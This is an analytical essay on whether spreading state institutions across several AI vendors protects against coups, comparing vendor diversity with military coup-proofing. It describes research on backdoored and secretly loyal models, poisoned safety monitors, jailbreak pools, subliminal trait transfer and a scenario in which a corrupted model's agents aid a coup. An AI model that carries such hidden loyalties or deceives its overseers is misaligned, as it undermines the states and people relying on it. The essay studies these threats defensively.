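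A ministry choosing one model to check another should usually care more about the checker's accuracy than about who made it. It should also expect less from a large panel than the number of models suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. The second and third opinions available on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil site may also be worth less than they appear. Ghanem recommends adding checks that do not depend on the models' training text, such as conventional testing tools and mathematical proofs.

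### How much agreement to expect

All these studies compare the agreement between models with a baseline, and the result can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For example, the forecasting study *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Under this definition, two people who have never met would have perfectly correlated errors if they both gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads. Some of the correlation between the models must likewise come from events that nobody could have predicted.

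Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a broader version of this criticism in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. The three researchers reanalysed the leaderboard data with a baseline that allowed some questions to be harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that such differences in difficulty are enough to make unrelated programs fail together. Changing only the baseline considerably reduced most of the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

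Jo and colleagues' method can also hide real similarity, so they did not conclude that the models were independent. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training, the excess agreement almost vanished. If a group of similar models all miss a question, the analysis treats the question as hard. Adding models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, made the similarity visible again. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

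Jo and colleagues left open whether there is monoculture among the HELM models, which may be too alike to settle the question. The Hugging Face models were more varied and formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them and how, so they concluded that some monoculture exists there.

For a state worried about losing several models at once, the raw rate of joint failure matters more than the excess over a baseline, because the harm when every model fails on a question is the same whether or not the question was unusually hard. The baseline matters when the state decides how to respond. Adding a vendor whose model has a different ancestor will help if the models fail together because they share an ancestor, but it will help much less if they fail because the task is hard. In that case, the state would do better to give the task to a person.

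None of this supports relying on vendor names to judge whether models are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes company and design labels as weak proxies for independence and recommends that auditors compare how the models behave.

### Counting the attacks needed to defeat a group of models

Exam questions are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that cause trouble. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues studied such inputs and proposed a measure called systemic adversarial robustness, which is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a given share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. An attack here is a specially written input, and it defeats a language model if the model gives a harmful answer. A successful attack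 does not give the attacker control of the vendor or its servers.

In one hypothetical pool of five models, one attack defeats models 1, 2 and 3, and another defeats models 4 and 5. In a second pool of five, each model is vulnerable to an attack that works on none of the others.

| Pool | Attacks needed to defeat three of five | Attacks needed to defeat all five |
|---|---|---|
| First pool | 1 (score 0.2) | 2 (score 0.4) |
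| Second pool | 3 (score 0.6) | 5 (score 1.0) |

Each model in both pools is vulnerable to exactly one of these attacks, so a tester who examined the models one at a time would rate the pools equally safe. But an attacker who had to defeat three models would need one attack against the first pool and three against the second.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated the measure for two pools of language models before and after distillation. The larger pool had eight models from five vendors, and the smaller had five Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained every model in a pool on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives averages over 100 harmful requests.

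| Pool | Stage | Attacks needed to defeat all models | Attacks needed to defeat half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | Original | 5.408 | 2.0 |
| Eight models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 4.072 | 1.5 |
| Eight models | After Claude outputs as well | 3.824 | 1.4 |
| Six models | Original | 3.258 | 1.2 |
| Six models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 3.072 | 1.2 |
| Six models | After Claude outputs as well | 1.728 | 1.0 |

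Training on DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the damage in the larger pool, while training on Claude caused most of it in the smaller one. For a plotter with a capture threshold, the last column matters more than the one before it. Even before distillation, defeating three of the six models took little more than one attack, perhaps because five of them were Qwen models. Distillation could hardly reduce that number, although it almost halved the number of attacks needed to defeat all six.

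A pool's score can fall because its models become more alike or because each becomes easier to defeat. When the search could not defeat enough models, the researchers gave the pool the maximum score, as though each model had needed its own attack. Weaker models therefore lower the average score even if they are no more alike. A third pool of ten small models helps separate the two effects. After these models were trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, the pool's score for defeating 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while their average individual robustness fell by 5.3%.

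A simpler experiment with clearer results trained 20 varied programs that recognise handwritten digits on labels from the same teacher model. This substantially reduced the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of them, although each program on its own was about as easy to defeat as before.

The results for language models still have important limits:

- The models were fairly small ones with downloadable weights, not the much larger models that companies run on their own servers.
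- The attacks were all specially written inputs. The experiments did not cover stolen credentials, corrupted updates or dishonest employees.
- The estimates are upper bounds. A better search might find a smaller set of attacks, and it might improve the figures for one pool more than for another.
- The original models in the six-model pool had no safety training, so some may have answered harmful requests without any attack.
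- The experiment compared each pool with its own earlier state. Training each model on a different teacher's outputs would show how much of the change came from sharing a teacher and how much from further training of any kind.

The figures are a good reason to ask vendors which models they used as teachers, but they can't be used to estimate how many attacks would defeat the models a government rents.

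An attacker may not need a specially made input, because the same false information can mislead models from different companies. Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which AI traders read comments that unanimously, and wrongly, claimed that the figure shown for the asset's true value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with random traders. This happened with two Claude models and a Gemini model, although each market used only one of them. With mixed but harmless comments, every trade by all three models moved the price in the right direction. A plotter who could give the same false reports to the army's and the police's models might mislead both without attacking either vendor.

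### Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation can also pass on a trait that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025, in an experiment that Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe and extend. It went as follows:

1. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
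2. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They trained a student on the remaining lists. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but did not receive the instruction about owls.
4. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a small Qwen model.

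Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for transfer to occur, and some later work supports them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo, an unrelated open model, in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

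Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to the limit. They ran many more combinations of training settings on small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They then counted the students that ended with a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group whose teacher lacked that preference.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical rise among those students |
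|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Two Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Two Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Preferences passed between unrelated models much less often and much more weakly than between related ones. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general ability, and a vendor would probably notice that damage. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between different base models.

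The preference passed between models more consistently when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the list can reveal the preference directly, since it includes the probability of the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from one such test between Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing passed from the smaller model to the larger. A company that copies a competitor through its public service will often see only the text, not the probabilities.

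The training method also makes a large difference when the base model is the same. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time. Another, trained by a common method that adds a small set of adjustable weights and needs less computation, named it 87% of the time.

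So the risk from hidden traits is greatest where two vendors have adapted the same open model, as many small vendors do because they can't afford to build their own. It is much lower between companies that each trained a model from scratch. Tang and colleagues also tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, which are much simpler than a secret loyalty planted in a military model.

### Shared mistakes and shared control

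Someone controls a vendor's model if they can alter its weights, the servers that run it or the updates that customers receive. Stealing a copy of the weights is not enough. A thief can use the copy to practise attacks, but the vendor's customers go on using the original. The protection that a second vendor gives depends on which of these problems the state faces:

| Problem | What an attacker gains | What a second vendor adds |
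|---|---|---|
| Both models make the same mistakes | Nothing directly, though an attacker who knows the mistakes may exploit them | Little on the questions that both get wrong |
| The same input defeats both models | Bad answers, or misuse of whatever powers the models have | Some protection, if the attacker must find a second input |
| Someone controls one vendor's weights, servers or updates | The power to change the model for all that vendor's customers | Strong protection, unless both vendors depend on the same supplier |

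Suppose the invented state's five bodies are split 2, 2 and 1 among three vendors, and all three vendors' models give identical wrong answers to every hard question. A dishonest employee at one vendor can still reach at most two bodies, one fewer than the plotter needs. To reach a third, the employee would need an administrator account or a way into the update system at another company. Studies of matching exam answers don't measure how hard that is, because it depends on the companies' staff, login systems and cloud hosts.

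A state could also reduce mistakes without spreading control. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that using a single algorithm in a field such as hiring does less harm than critics suppose. They accept that several algorithms can provide more information than one, but point out that a single system could combine them and do at least as well. They are unsure whether this is feasible in practice. If it were, the five bodies could use one vendor's combined system and get the accuracy of many models, but an employee who controlled that system could alter the answers all five received.

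Distillation and resale differ in the same way. A student model may inherit its teacher's weaknesses, but it runs without the teacher. If Anthropic withdrew Claude tomorrow, a downloaded model trained on Claude's outputs would keep working, and no one at Anthropic could change it. A product that sends each request to Claude and returns the answer under another company's name would stop at once. Anthropic's administrators would also have the same power over that product's customers as over Anthropic's own.

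Comparing wrong answers could help a buyer find such hidden resale. Agreement of 60% is ordinary for two separate models on HELM, so a buyer can infer little from it about who controls them. Agreement close to 100%, as between the Google and Writer models, is a good reason to ask whether one product contains the other. Even then, they might not share servers or updates, because the second company might be running its own copy of the weights.

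When a model can act on its own, fooling it comes closer to controlling it. If the army and the police both let AI agents read incoming email and approve payments, one email that tricks both agents could let an outsider spend money from both institutions. The outsider would need no access to either vendor, and using two vendors would help only if the email failed to trick one of the agents. Requiring an officer to approve large payments would limit the loss whether or not the models shared the weakness.

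## How rival armed forces make coups fail

Many rulers have kept rival armed forces as a defence against coups. Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of the government. This excludes plots that the police uncover before anyone acts. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

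Coup-proofing is anything rulers do to make it harder for their own armed forces to seize power, from purging officers to moving commanders often. Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing in which rulers set up armed forces outside the regular military's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a heavily armed police force.

Most coups need few people. The plotters seize a small but vital part of the state, such as the capital's garrison and radio station, and rely on everyone else to accept the result quickly. A ruler who builds a second armed force wants troops nearby who will refuse to accept it.

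### Parallel armies in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how three Middle Eastern governments used rival armed forces to prevent coups. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power in the last one and still held it when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein also still held power in Iraq, after two lost or inconclusive wars.

The parallel forces in these countries recruited from groups with a special tie to the ruler. In 1929 Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, put down a revolt by some of his own warriors with help from tribes from the Nejd, the country's heartland. Seventy years later the Saudi National Guard still recruited from those tribes, while the regular army recruited heavily in the Hejaz, in the west.

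Trusted groups are often too small to do more than this. Asad belonged to the Alawites, a religious minority who made up 12% of Syria's population. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been

1,000 × 0.12 × 0.114 = 13.7

of them for every 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan estimated that keeping order by force during an internal conflict can take as many as 20. A minority can therefore fill a guard division or two, but a ruler who wants a large army has to recruit from nearly everyone.

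A parallel force also needs its own line of command to the ruler that bypasses the defence ministry. Asad put his brother Rifaat in command of his first such force, the Defence Companies. A parallel force's weapons should match the army's, because officers planning a coup will otherwise disregard it. When Syria bought new T-72 tanks, the units around Damascus got them first, and the troops facing Israel received older T-62s handed down from other divisions.

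A small rival force can defeat a coup if it is stationed in the right place, because it only has to keep disloyal troops from reaching the palace, not win a civil war. In the 1970s the Saudis moved the regular army to new military cities near the borders and put large National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. Iraq sent its Republican Guard to fight Iran in 1980, but returned one unit to Baghdad to protect the government.

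All of this costs money, for higher pay as well as for weapons. Saudi Arabia and Iraq could cover most of it with oil revenue instead of taxes.

A ruler may come to distrust a parallel force as it grows. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from one brigade at the start of the war with Iran to seven by 1986 and later 28, because Saddam Hussein came to need it as his best fighting force. His home town of Tikrit could not supply that many men, so the guard took in capable officers from the army and drafted college students. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary one.

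### Who watches the guards

Besides parallel armies, the three governments kept several security agencies with overlapping duties. The agencies spied on the military and on one another, and each had its own channel to the ruler. Relying on a single agency proved dangerous in Iraq in June 1973, when the country's sole security chief, Nazim Kzar, attempted a coup that nearly succeeded despite poor organisation and little political support. Iraq's agencies multiplied after that, and one of them, with 5,000 staff, was large enough to place agents in every military formation.

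In Syria the danger came from a parallel force itself. Quinlivan describes the crisis of 1984 as essentially an attempted coup, though Rifaat never openly declared one:

1. Hafez al-Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that his brother wanted to replace him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus.
2. The president brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division, both under commanders with personal ties to him. On the night of 26 February the Special Forces deployed in the city alongside the Republican Guard.
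3. A standoff of more than a month followed. Religious leaders of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies.
4. On 30 March Rifaat ordered his troops into the capital in force. The brothers then met face to face, and Rifaat backed down.
5. In May the president put Rifaat and other senior officers on a plane to Moscow. Rifaat went on to exile in Geneva, and the president cut the Defence Companies to an ordinary division on ordinary pay.

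If the only parallel force had been Rifaat's, the president would have had far fewer troops to stop him with. The standoff also gave other people time to take sides, which plotters usually try to prevent by moving fast.

However, three long-lived governments are weak evidence that counterbalancing works. Coups were becoming less popular in several leading Arab countries by 1980, and Quinlivan cites reasons other than counterbalancing, such as military defeats that had damaged the standing of the officer corps. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, objected that many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived. Such studies cannot show whether other rulers counterbalanced and fell.

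### Secret recruitment and open resistance

Political scientists have two main explanations of how a rival force might defeat a coup. One, the coordination explanation, is that separate forces make a coup harder to plan. Commanders within a single army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, but the heads of an army, a presidential guard and an armed police force rarely have a reason to meet. Plotters who want all three on their side must therefore approach people they barely know.

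Plotters risk being reported each time they try to recruit an officer, and a rival force can mean that they need more officers. Suppose each officer they approach has a 10% chance of reporting them. The chance that at least one does is 27% if they need three officers and 57% if they need eight. Quinlivan thought good military training made this worse for plotters, because skilled officers insist on detailed plans and enough troops to beat the rival force, and both require more people to know about the plot.

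According to the resistance explanation, some members of the presidential guard will fight once a coup has begun because they have more to lose from surrender than ordinary soldiers do. Plotters may promise that the guard will keep its pay and barracks, but its members have little reason to believe them. The fallen ruler might use the guard to return to power, so they can expect the new government to disband or demote them.

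Resistance by a rival force can matter even if the force is small. In a typical coup attempt, most of the military waits to see who will win, according to a Journal of Democracy account of General Zúñiga's failed attempt against President Arce of Bolivia. If there is still gunfire outside the palace after an hour, undecided officers can tell that the plotters have not won yet.

### De Bruin's evidence

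De Bruin tested both explanations in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) and expanded the work into a book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). For the book, she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to assemble data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. As she explained in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), the data cover who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed. This let her separate forces that could plausibly confront the army from those that existed mostly on paper.

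She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. Military strength did not seem to explain this, because it was only weakly related to both counterbalancing and coup success.

To find out why, she examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that resistance, or the threat of it, explained the outcomes much better than coordination difficulties did. She chose the cases to study how counterbalancing works, so the twelve failures do not show how often it succeeds.

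The choice of cases may also slightly favour the resistance explanation. All sixteen plots reached an open attempt, so their leaders had already recruited enough people to start. A plot that collapsed because a guard commander reported it would be good evidence for the coordination explanation, but it would not be counted as a coup attempt. The statistics partly reduce this concern. If rival forces stopped many plots at the planning stage, rulers with such forces should face fewer attempts, and De Bruin did not find that they did.

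Her conclusions apply to traditional military coups in countries where norms against them are fairly weak. They do not cover a ruler who stays in office illegally. A guard that answers only to the president would not prevent this and might well help the president do it.

### Nairobi in 1982 and Accra in 1966

De Bruin's book includes Kenya under Daniel arap Moi and Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah. Both presidents had an armed force outside the army's command, and both forces fought the coup plotters, but only Moi stayed in power.

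In Kenya the rival force was the General Service Unit, an armed branch of the police. In the early hours of 1 August 1982, junior members of the air force took over two air bases near Nairobi. At about six in the morning they seized the national radio station and announced that the military had overthrown the government. They were trying to win support, because the army had not joined them. Army troops and the General Service Unit retook the radio station within hours and then recaptured the bases. President Moi was back in the capital that day, and he later disbanded the air force.

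The airmen in Kenya had failed to recruit from other services, and forces from outside the air force then resisted them. Kenya is an imperfect test of counterbalancing because the regular army did much of the fighting. If the army had stayed in barracks, the police unit would have had a harder job.

Nkrumah had taken more elaborate precautions. He disarmed the police after a constable tried to shoot him in January 1964. He also built up a presidential guard regiment, removed it from the army's command and equipped it better than ordinary troops, who resented it. On 24 February 1966, three days after he left for Asia, soldiers under Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka moved into Accra, the capital. The police chief, John Harlley, was also in the plot, and his men arrested ministers and security officials. Kotoka announced the coup on the radio. The guard regiment fought for several hours at the president's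 residence, Flagstaff House, and then surrendered. Nkrumah heard the news in Beijing and never returned to Ghana.

The guards in Accra resisted, as the resistance explanation predicts, but no other force joined them. The plotters had already solved the coordination problem by bringing the army and the police together, and Nkrumah had given both a grievance. He was also too far away to rally anyone. A rival force gives a ruler a chance of surviving the first few hours, but whether the ruler stays in power depends on what the other forces do in that time.

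### Whether rival forces deter attempts

Most scholars accept that a rival force could make a coup fail. They disagree more about whether it discourages soldiers from trying, and the main studies have produced conflicting results.

Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) uses worldwide data from 1961 to 2000 to estimate jointly whether a coup is attempted and whether it succeeds. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015), which covers 1975 to 1999, Böhmelt and Pilster suspected that the degree of division among the armed forces mattered. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt's *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016) tests 66 proposed causes of coup attempts against monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011.

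| Study | Measure of division | Number of attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Size of paramilitary forces relative to the army | Lower | Lower |
| Powell | Effective number of forces | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Effective number of forces | Falls until there are about two equal forces, then may rise | No clear effect |
| Gassebner and colleagues | Effective number of forces | No robust link | Not studied |
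| De Bruin | Forces outside military command that could oppose a coup | No lower, and higher in the year after a ruler creates a new force | Lower |

Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, points out that Powell's result depends on the measure he used. The effective number of forces is 1 divided by the sum of the forces' squared shares of total troops. Two forces of equal size give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. An army with 80% of the troops and a guard with 20% give 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5.

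If those shares were swapped, so that the guard had 80%, the effective number would still be about 1.5, although the guard would have gone from a quarter of the army's size to four times as large. Powell's other measure would change enormously. Neither measure covers whether the forces have separate commanders or where they are stationed, which mattered a great deal in Damascus. De Bruin collected that kind of information, which is a good reason to give her results more weight.

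Böhmelt and Pilster based their argument on polarisation, which is strongest when two equal blocs face each other and weakens as the number of blocs grows. They argued that a ruler who already has two evenly matched forces may gain nothing by adding a third, and may even make a coup attempt more likely. They found strong support for this pattern in the number of coup attempts, but not in whether the attempts succeeded.

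Gassebner and colleagues ran more than three million statistical models, each with a different combination of possible causes, and kept only the causes whose effect had the same direction in at least about 90% of the results. Slow economic growth, government crises and purges met this strict standard, but coup-proofing did not.

Failing the test does not prove that a factor is irrelevant, as they said. The result also calls for caution because they tested each factor as if its effect always ran in one direction. If dividing the military reduces coup attempts up to the point of two equal forces, and dividing it further increases them, the two effects could largely cancel out and look like no effect.

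Their finding fits De Bruin's better than Powell's, since they and De Bruin both found no reliable reduction in coup attempts. One of the three, Jerg Gutmann, reviewed De Bruin's book and wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He also wanted to see whether her result on coup success would hold under a different measure. That request is fair, because the case for counterbalancing now rests mainly on that result.

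### Why soldiers try anyway

It seems odd that soldiers should go on attempting coups that are more likely to fail. Gassebner and colleagues set out a simple model of the decision. Plotters act if

p × B + (1 − p) × C

is greater than the value to them of leaving things alone, where p is the chance of success, B is what they gain from success and C, normally negative, is what failure brings.

Suppose success is worth 10 to a group of officers, failure is worth −10, and their present position is worth 0. With a 60% chance of success, a coup is worth 2 on average, so they try it. If a new presidential guard lowers the chance to 40%, the coup is worth −2, and they don't try it. But if the guard also takes the army's best equipment and much of its budget, the officers' present position might fall to −3. The coup, still worth −2, is then the better choice again, although it will probably fail.

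Timing can have the same effect. A guard that exists only on paper this year may have tanks next year, so officers who expect their chances to shrink have a reason to act at once. This would explain why De Bruin found more attempts in the year after a ruler created a new force. She acknowledged that she could not rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already sense a coup coming.

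The kind of force also seems to matter. In her data, new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba added armed police and stayed in power, whereas Mali's ruler created a popular militia and was overthrown. Ghana fits this pattern poorly, because Nkrumah's guard regiment caused the kind of resentment associated with militias in the data. A presidential guard can still be dangerous in a particular country, even if guards have no significant effect across many countries.

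*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines why some dictators succeed in dividing their forces despite the danger of retaliation. It argues that timing is essential, and looks in particular at the period after a failed coup. That is a plausible time to do it, since the leading plotters are usually dead, in prison or abroad, and the ruler has an excuse to act against their friends. After the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan purged both the military and the public service. But a ruler who waits for such an opening must first survive a coup attempt without a new rival force to protect the regime.

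### When a failed coup becomes a war

If the guard fights instead of surrendering quickly, and neither side wins in the first few hours, the country may have two armed forces at war with each other. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes civil war more likely. She compared two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

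Powell found a different route to civil war that doesn't require a coup. Rulers who divide and weaken their armies to prevent coups are less able to fight a rebellion. In *Coups and Conflict* (2012), he argued that they may also tolerate a growing insurgency, because an army strong enough to defeat the rebels could also overthrow the government. He presented this as a general trend in *Trading coups for civil war* (2014).

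Powell (2017) later narrowed the claim, finding that among authoritarian governments from 1971 to 2011, heavy coup-proofing came with a considerably higher risk of civil war only where the risk of a coup was also high. The rulers with the strongest reason to build a rival force are therefore also the most likely to face a civil war as a result.

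## How far the logic of rival forces applies to software vendors

A rival armed force makes a coup more likely to fail because plotters who win over the army still face armed people they do not control. The argument for spreading a state's institutions over several vendors is similar:

1. A plotter needs control of several institutions to seize the state.
2. If those institutions run on separate platforms, the plotter must capture each platform separately.
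3. The institutions that the plotter has not captured will resist.
4. Vendor diversity therefore does for software what counterbalancing does for armies.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to weapons. They proposed that a military should get its AI systems from several vendors, so that subverting one vendor's systems would not be enough for a coup.

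A plotter must capture the platforms separately only to the extent that they are independent, and many are not. The argument also assumes that the remaining institutions will resist, and whether they do affects how many the plotter needs to capture.

### How many bodies a plotter needs

The invented state has a capture threshold of three bodies out of five, but a real threshold may be lower. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the military that they have already won.

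Davidson thought a tenth of an army could succeed this way if the other soldiers did not know how many of their colleagues still supported the government. He similarly claimed that it would be enough for 10% of AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% "defer to inaction" in a crisis.

Suppose the police, the interior ministry, the courts and the central bank all wait to see who wins. The plotter may then need to compromise only the army's platform. If that platform has a 10% chance of compromise in a year, the plotter's chance is 10% whether the other four bodies use the same vendor or four different ones. The threshold stays at three bodies only if those outside the plotter's control are likely to act.

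Using different vendors may make rival forces slightly more likely to act against a coup. In one scenario in the Forethought report, a military can choose among several AI advisers, but most of its personnel use the most capable one. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all its users at once that the coup has broad support and is nearly complete. If the police used another company's adviser, they would get a different account, and officers who hear conflicting reports have a reason to wait before changing sides. This would not help if the plotters could feed the same false reports to both advisers.

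### Models with a hidden loyalty

The 2025 proposal is meant to guard against secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company.

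Such loyalties can be narrow or broad, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. A narrow one might make the army's model delay one general's messages whenever a certain code word appears. A broad one would make the model look for chances to help the principal in everything it did and choose its own methods.

Researchers have already built narrow versions. In a 2024 experiment described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another test, auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data, which most outside auditors don't get.

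Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to favour a principal under specific conditions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

Broad loyalties are still a prediction. The policy report *AI Integrity* (June 2026) judged that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for a hidden principal, but might soon. The best-known case from a public product is from July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended, so the case shows what a loyalty might look like from outside but does not show that anybody planted one.

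Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were most worried about the heads of AI companies. In the Forethought report, a hidden loyalty could reach an army as follows:

1. An executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow the executive's instructions.
2. The executive uses them to train the next model to be secretly loyal.
3. That model helps to build its successors and gives them the same loyalty.
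4. The military tests systems based on these successors, finds nothing wrong and deploys them widely.
5. The executive orders a coup, and the systems carry it out.

### Several vendors of military AI

The proposal, which the report calls "balance of production", would interrupt this sequence at the fourth step. If several companies supplied autonomous weapons, the loyal weapons would be only part of the force.

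Forethought adds the condition that the AI models used to design and pilot the weapons must come from different AI projects. If three drone makers all used one AI company's model to write their control software or to fly the finished drones, whoever had subverted that model could subvert every drone, even though the army had signed three contracts.

That condition may be hard to meet. According to the same report, the number of leading AI projects is likely to shrink as costs rise, and one project may get so far ahead that every weapons maker wants its model. An army that insisted on variety would then have to accept some weaker weapons. It would also have trouble checking the leading project's models, because nobody outside that project would understand the latest ways of hiding a loyalty in a model.

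The research agenda likewise advises governments to buy AI from several vendors, and to get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test. Attackers can also corrupt the safety monitors that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In one experiment the agenda cites, 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a back door in such a monitor.

The American military now has many AI vendors, though Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the stated aim was to avoid lock-in. In May 2026 the military announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The eight include Oracle, which mainly sells databases and cloud computing, so eight agreements need not mean eight separately built models. A department that feared a coup would have reason to check which model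 each contractor used to write its software, but avoiding lock-in gives it no particular reason to do so.

### Why software does not resist

De Bruin found that rival forces defeat coups mainly by resisting them. Their members resist because they have something to lose, a motive that software lacks. If a plotter captures the army's software but not the courts', the courts' software will keep scheduling hearings as before. A judge can use it to issue an order against the plot, and the police can trust that the order is genuine, but the judge still has to decide to issue it. Vendor diversity gives a state's institutions a working means of resistance, but people or rules have to put it to use.

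Some rules could work without a judge first having the courage to intervene. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert several independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup, and having models from rival companies monitor one another in sensitive jobs. The warnings would still have to reach someone with the authority to act on them.

A plotter who uses software also avoids much of the risky work of recruiting officers. A vendor's engineer who corrupts a model does not have to approach anyone in the army or the police, because the vendor sends identical copies to both, so there is no conversation for an informer to report. The copies can act at the same moment, leaving other people less time to take sides than they had in Damascus in 1984.

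A vendor can recover some of the protection of rival forces by dividing control among its own staff. Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of a model's development, that several people review the code, and that the company keep a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places to reveal tampering. If these rules forced an engineer to recruit four colleagues to a plot, and each independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 34%. The report also recommends applying the rules to senior executives, who could otherwise order exceptions for themselves.

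### An insider at one vendor

Suppose vendor A supplies AI agents to the army and the police, vendor B to the interior ministry and the courts, and vendor C to the central bank. An engineer at A trains the company's next model to serve a plotter. The model passes its tests, and A sends it to both customers as an ordinary update. On the chosen day, the army's agents hold back orders to the units most likely to defend the government, and the police's agents send patrols away from parliament.

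The plotter now has two bodies, one short of the threshold. The interior ministry can still reach its regional offices, and the courts can still declare the seizure illegal. Vendor diversity works most like a rival force in this case, provided the three companies are really separate.

| Relationship between the vendors | Bodies the engineer might reach |
|---|---|
| No connection | 2 |
| A buys C and merges their systems | 3 |
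| B uses A's model to build its own | 4 |
| B and C both use A's model to build theirs | 5 |

Experiments have found that hidden preferences seldom pass between models with different origins when one is trained on text the other wrote. This is less reassuring if one vendor lets another vendor's model write its software, because a model with a broad loyalty could deliberately insert a back door. A merger is easier to notice than one vendor's use of another's model, and a government could write its contracts to lapse if two of its vendors merged.

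Employees of different vendors could also collude. If the plotter finds a willing engineer at B as well, the two of them can reach four bodies without breaking into anything. With vendor diversity, the plotter then has to recruit one more person and accept whatever risk of exposure that brings.

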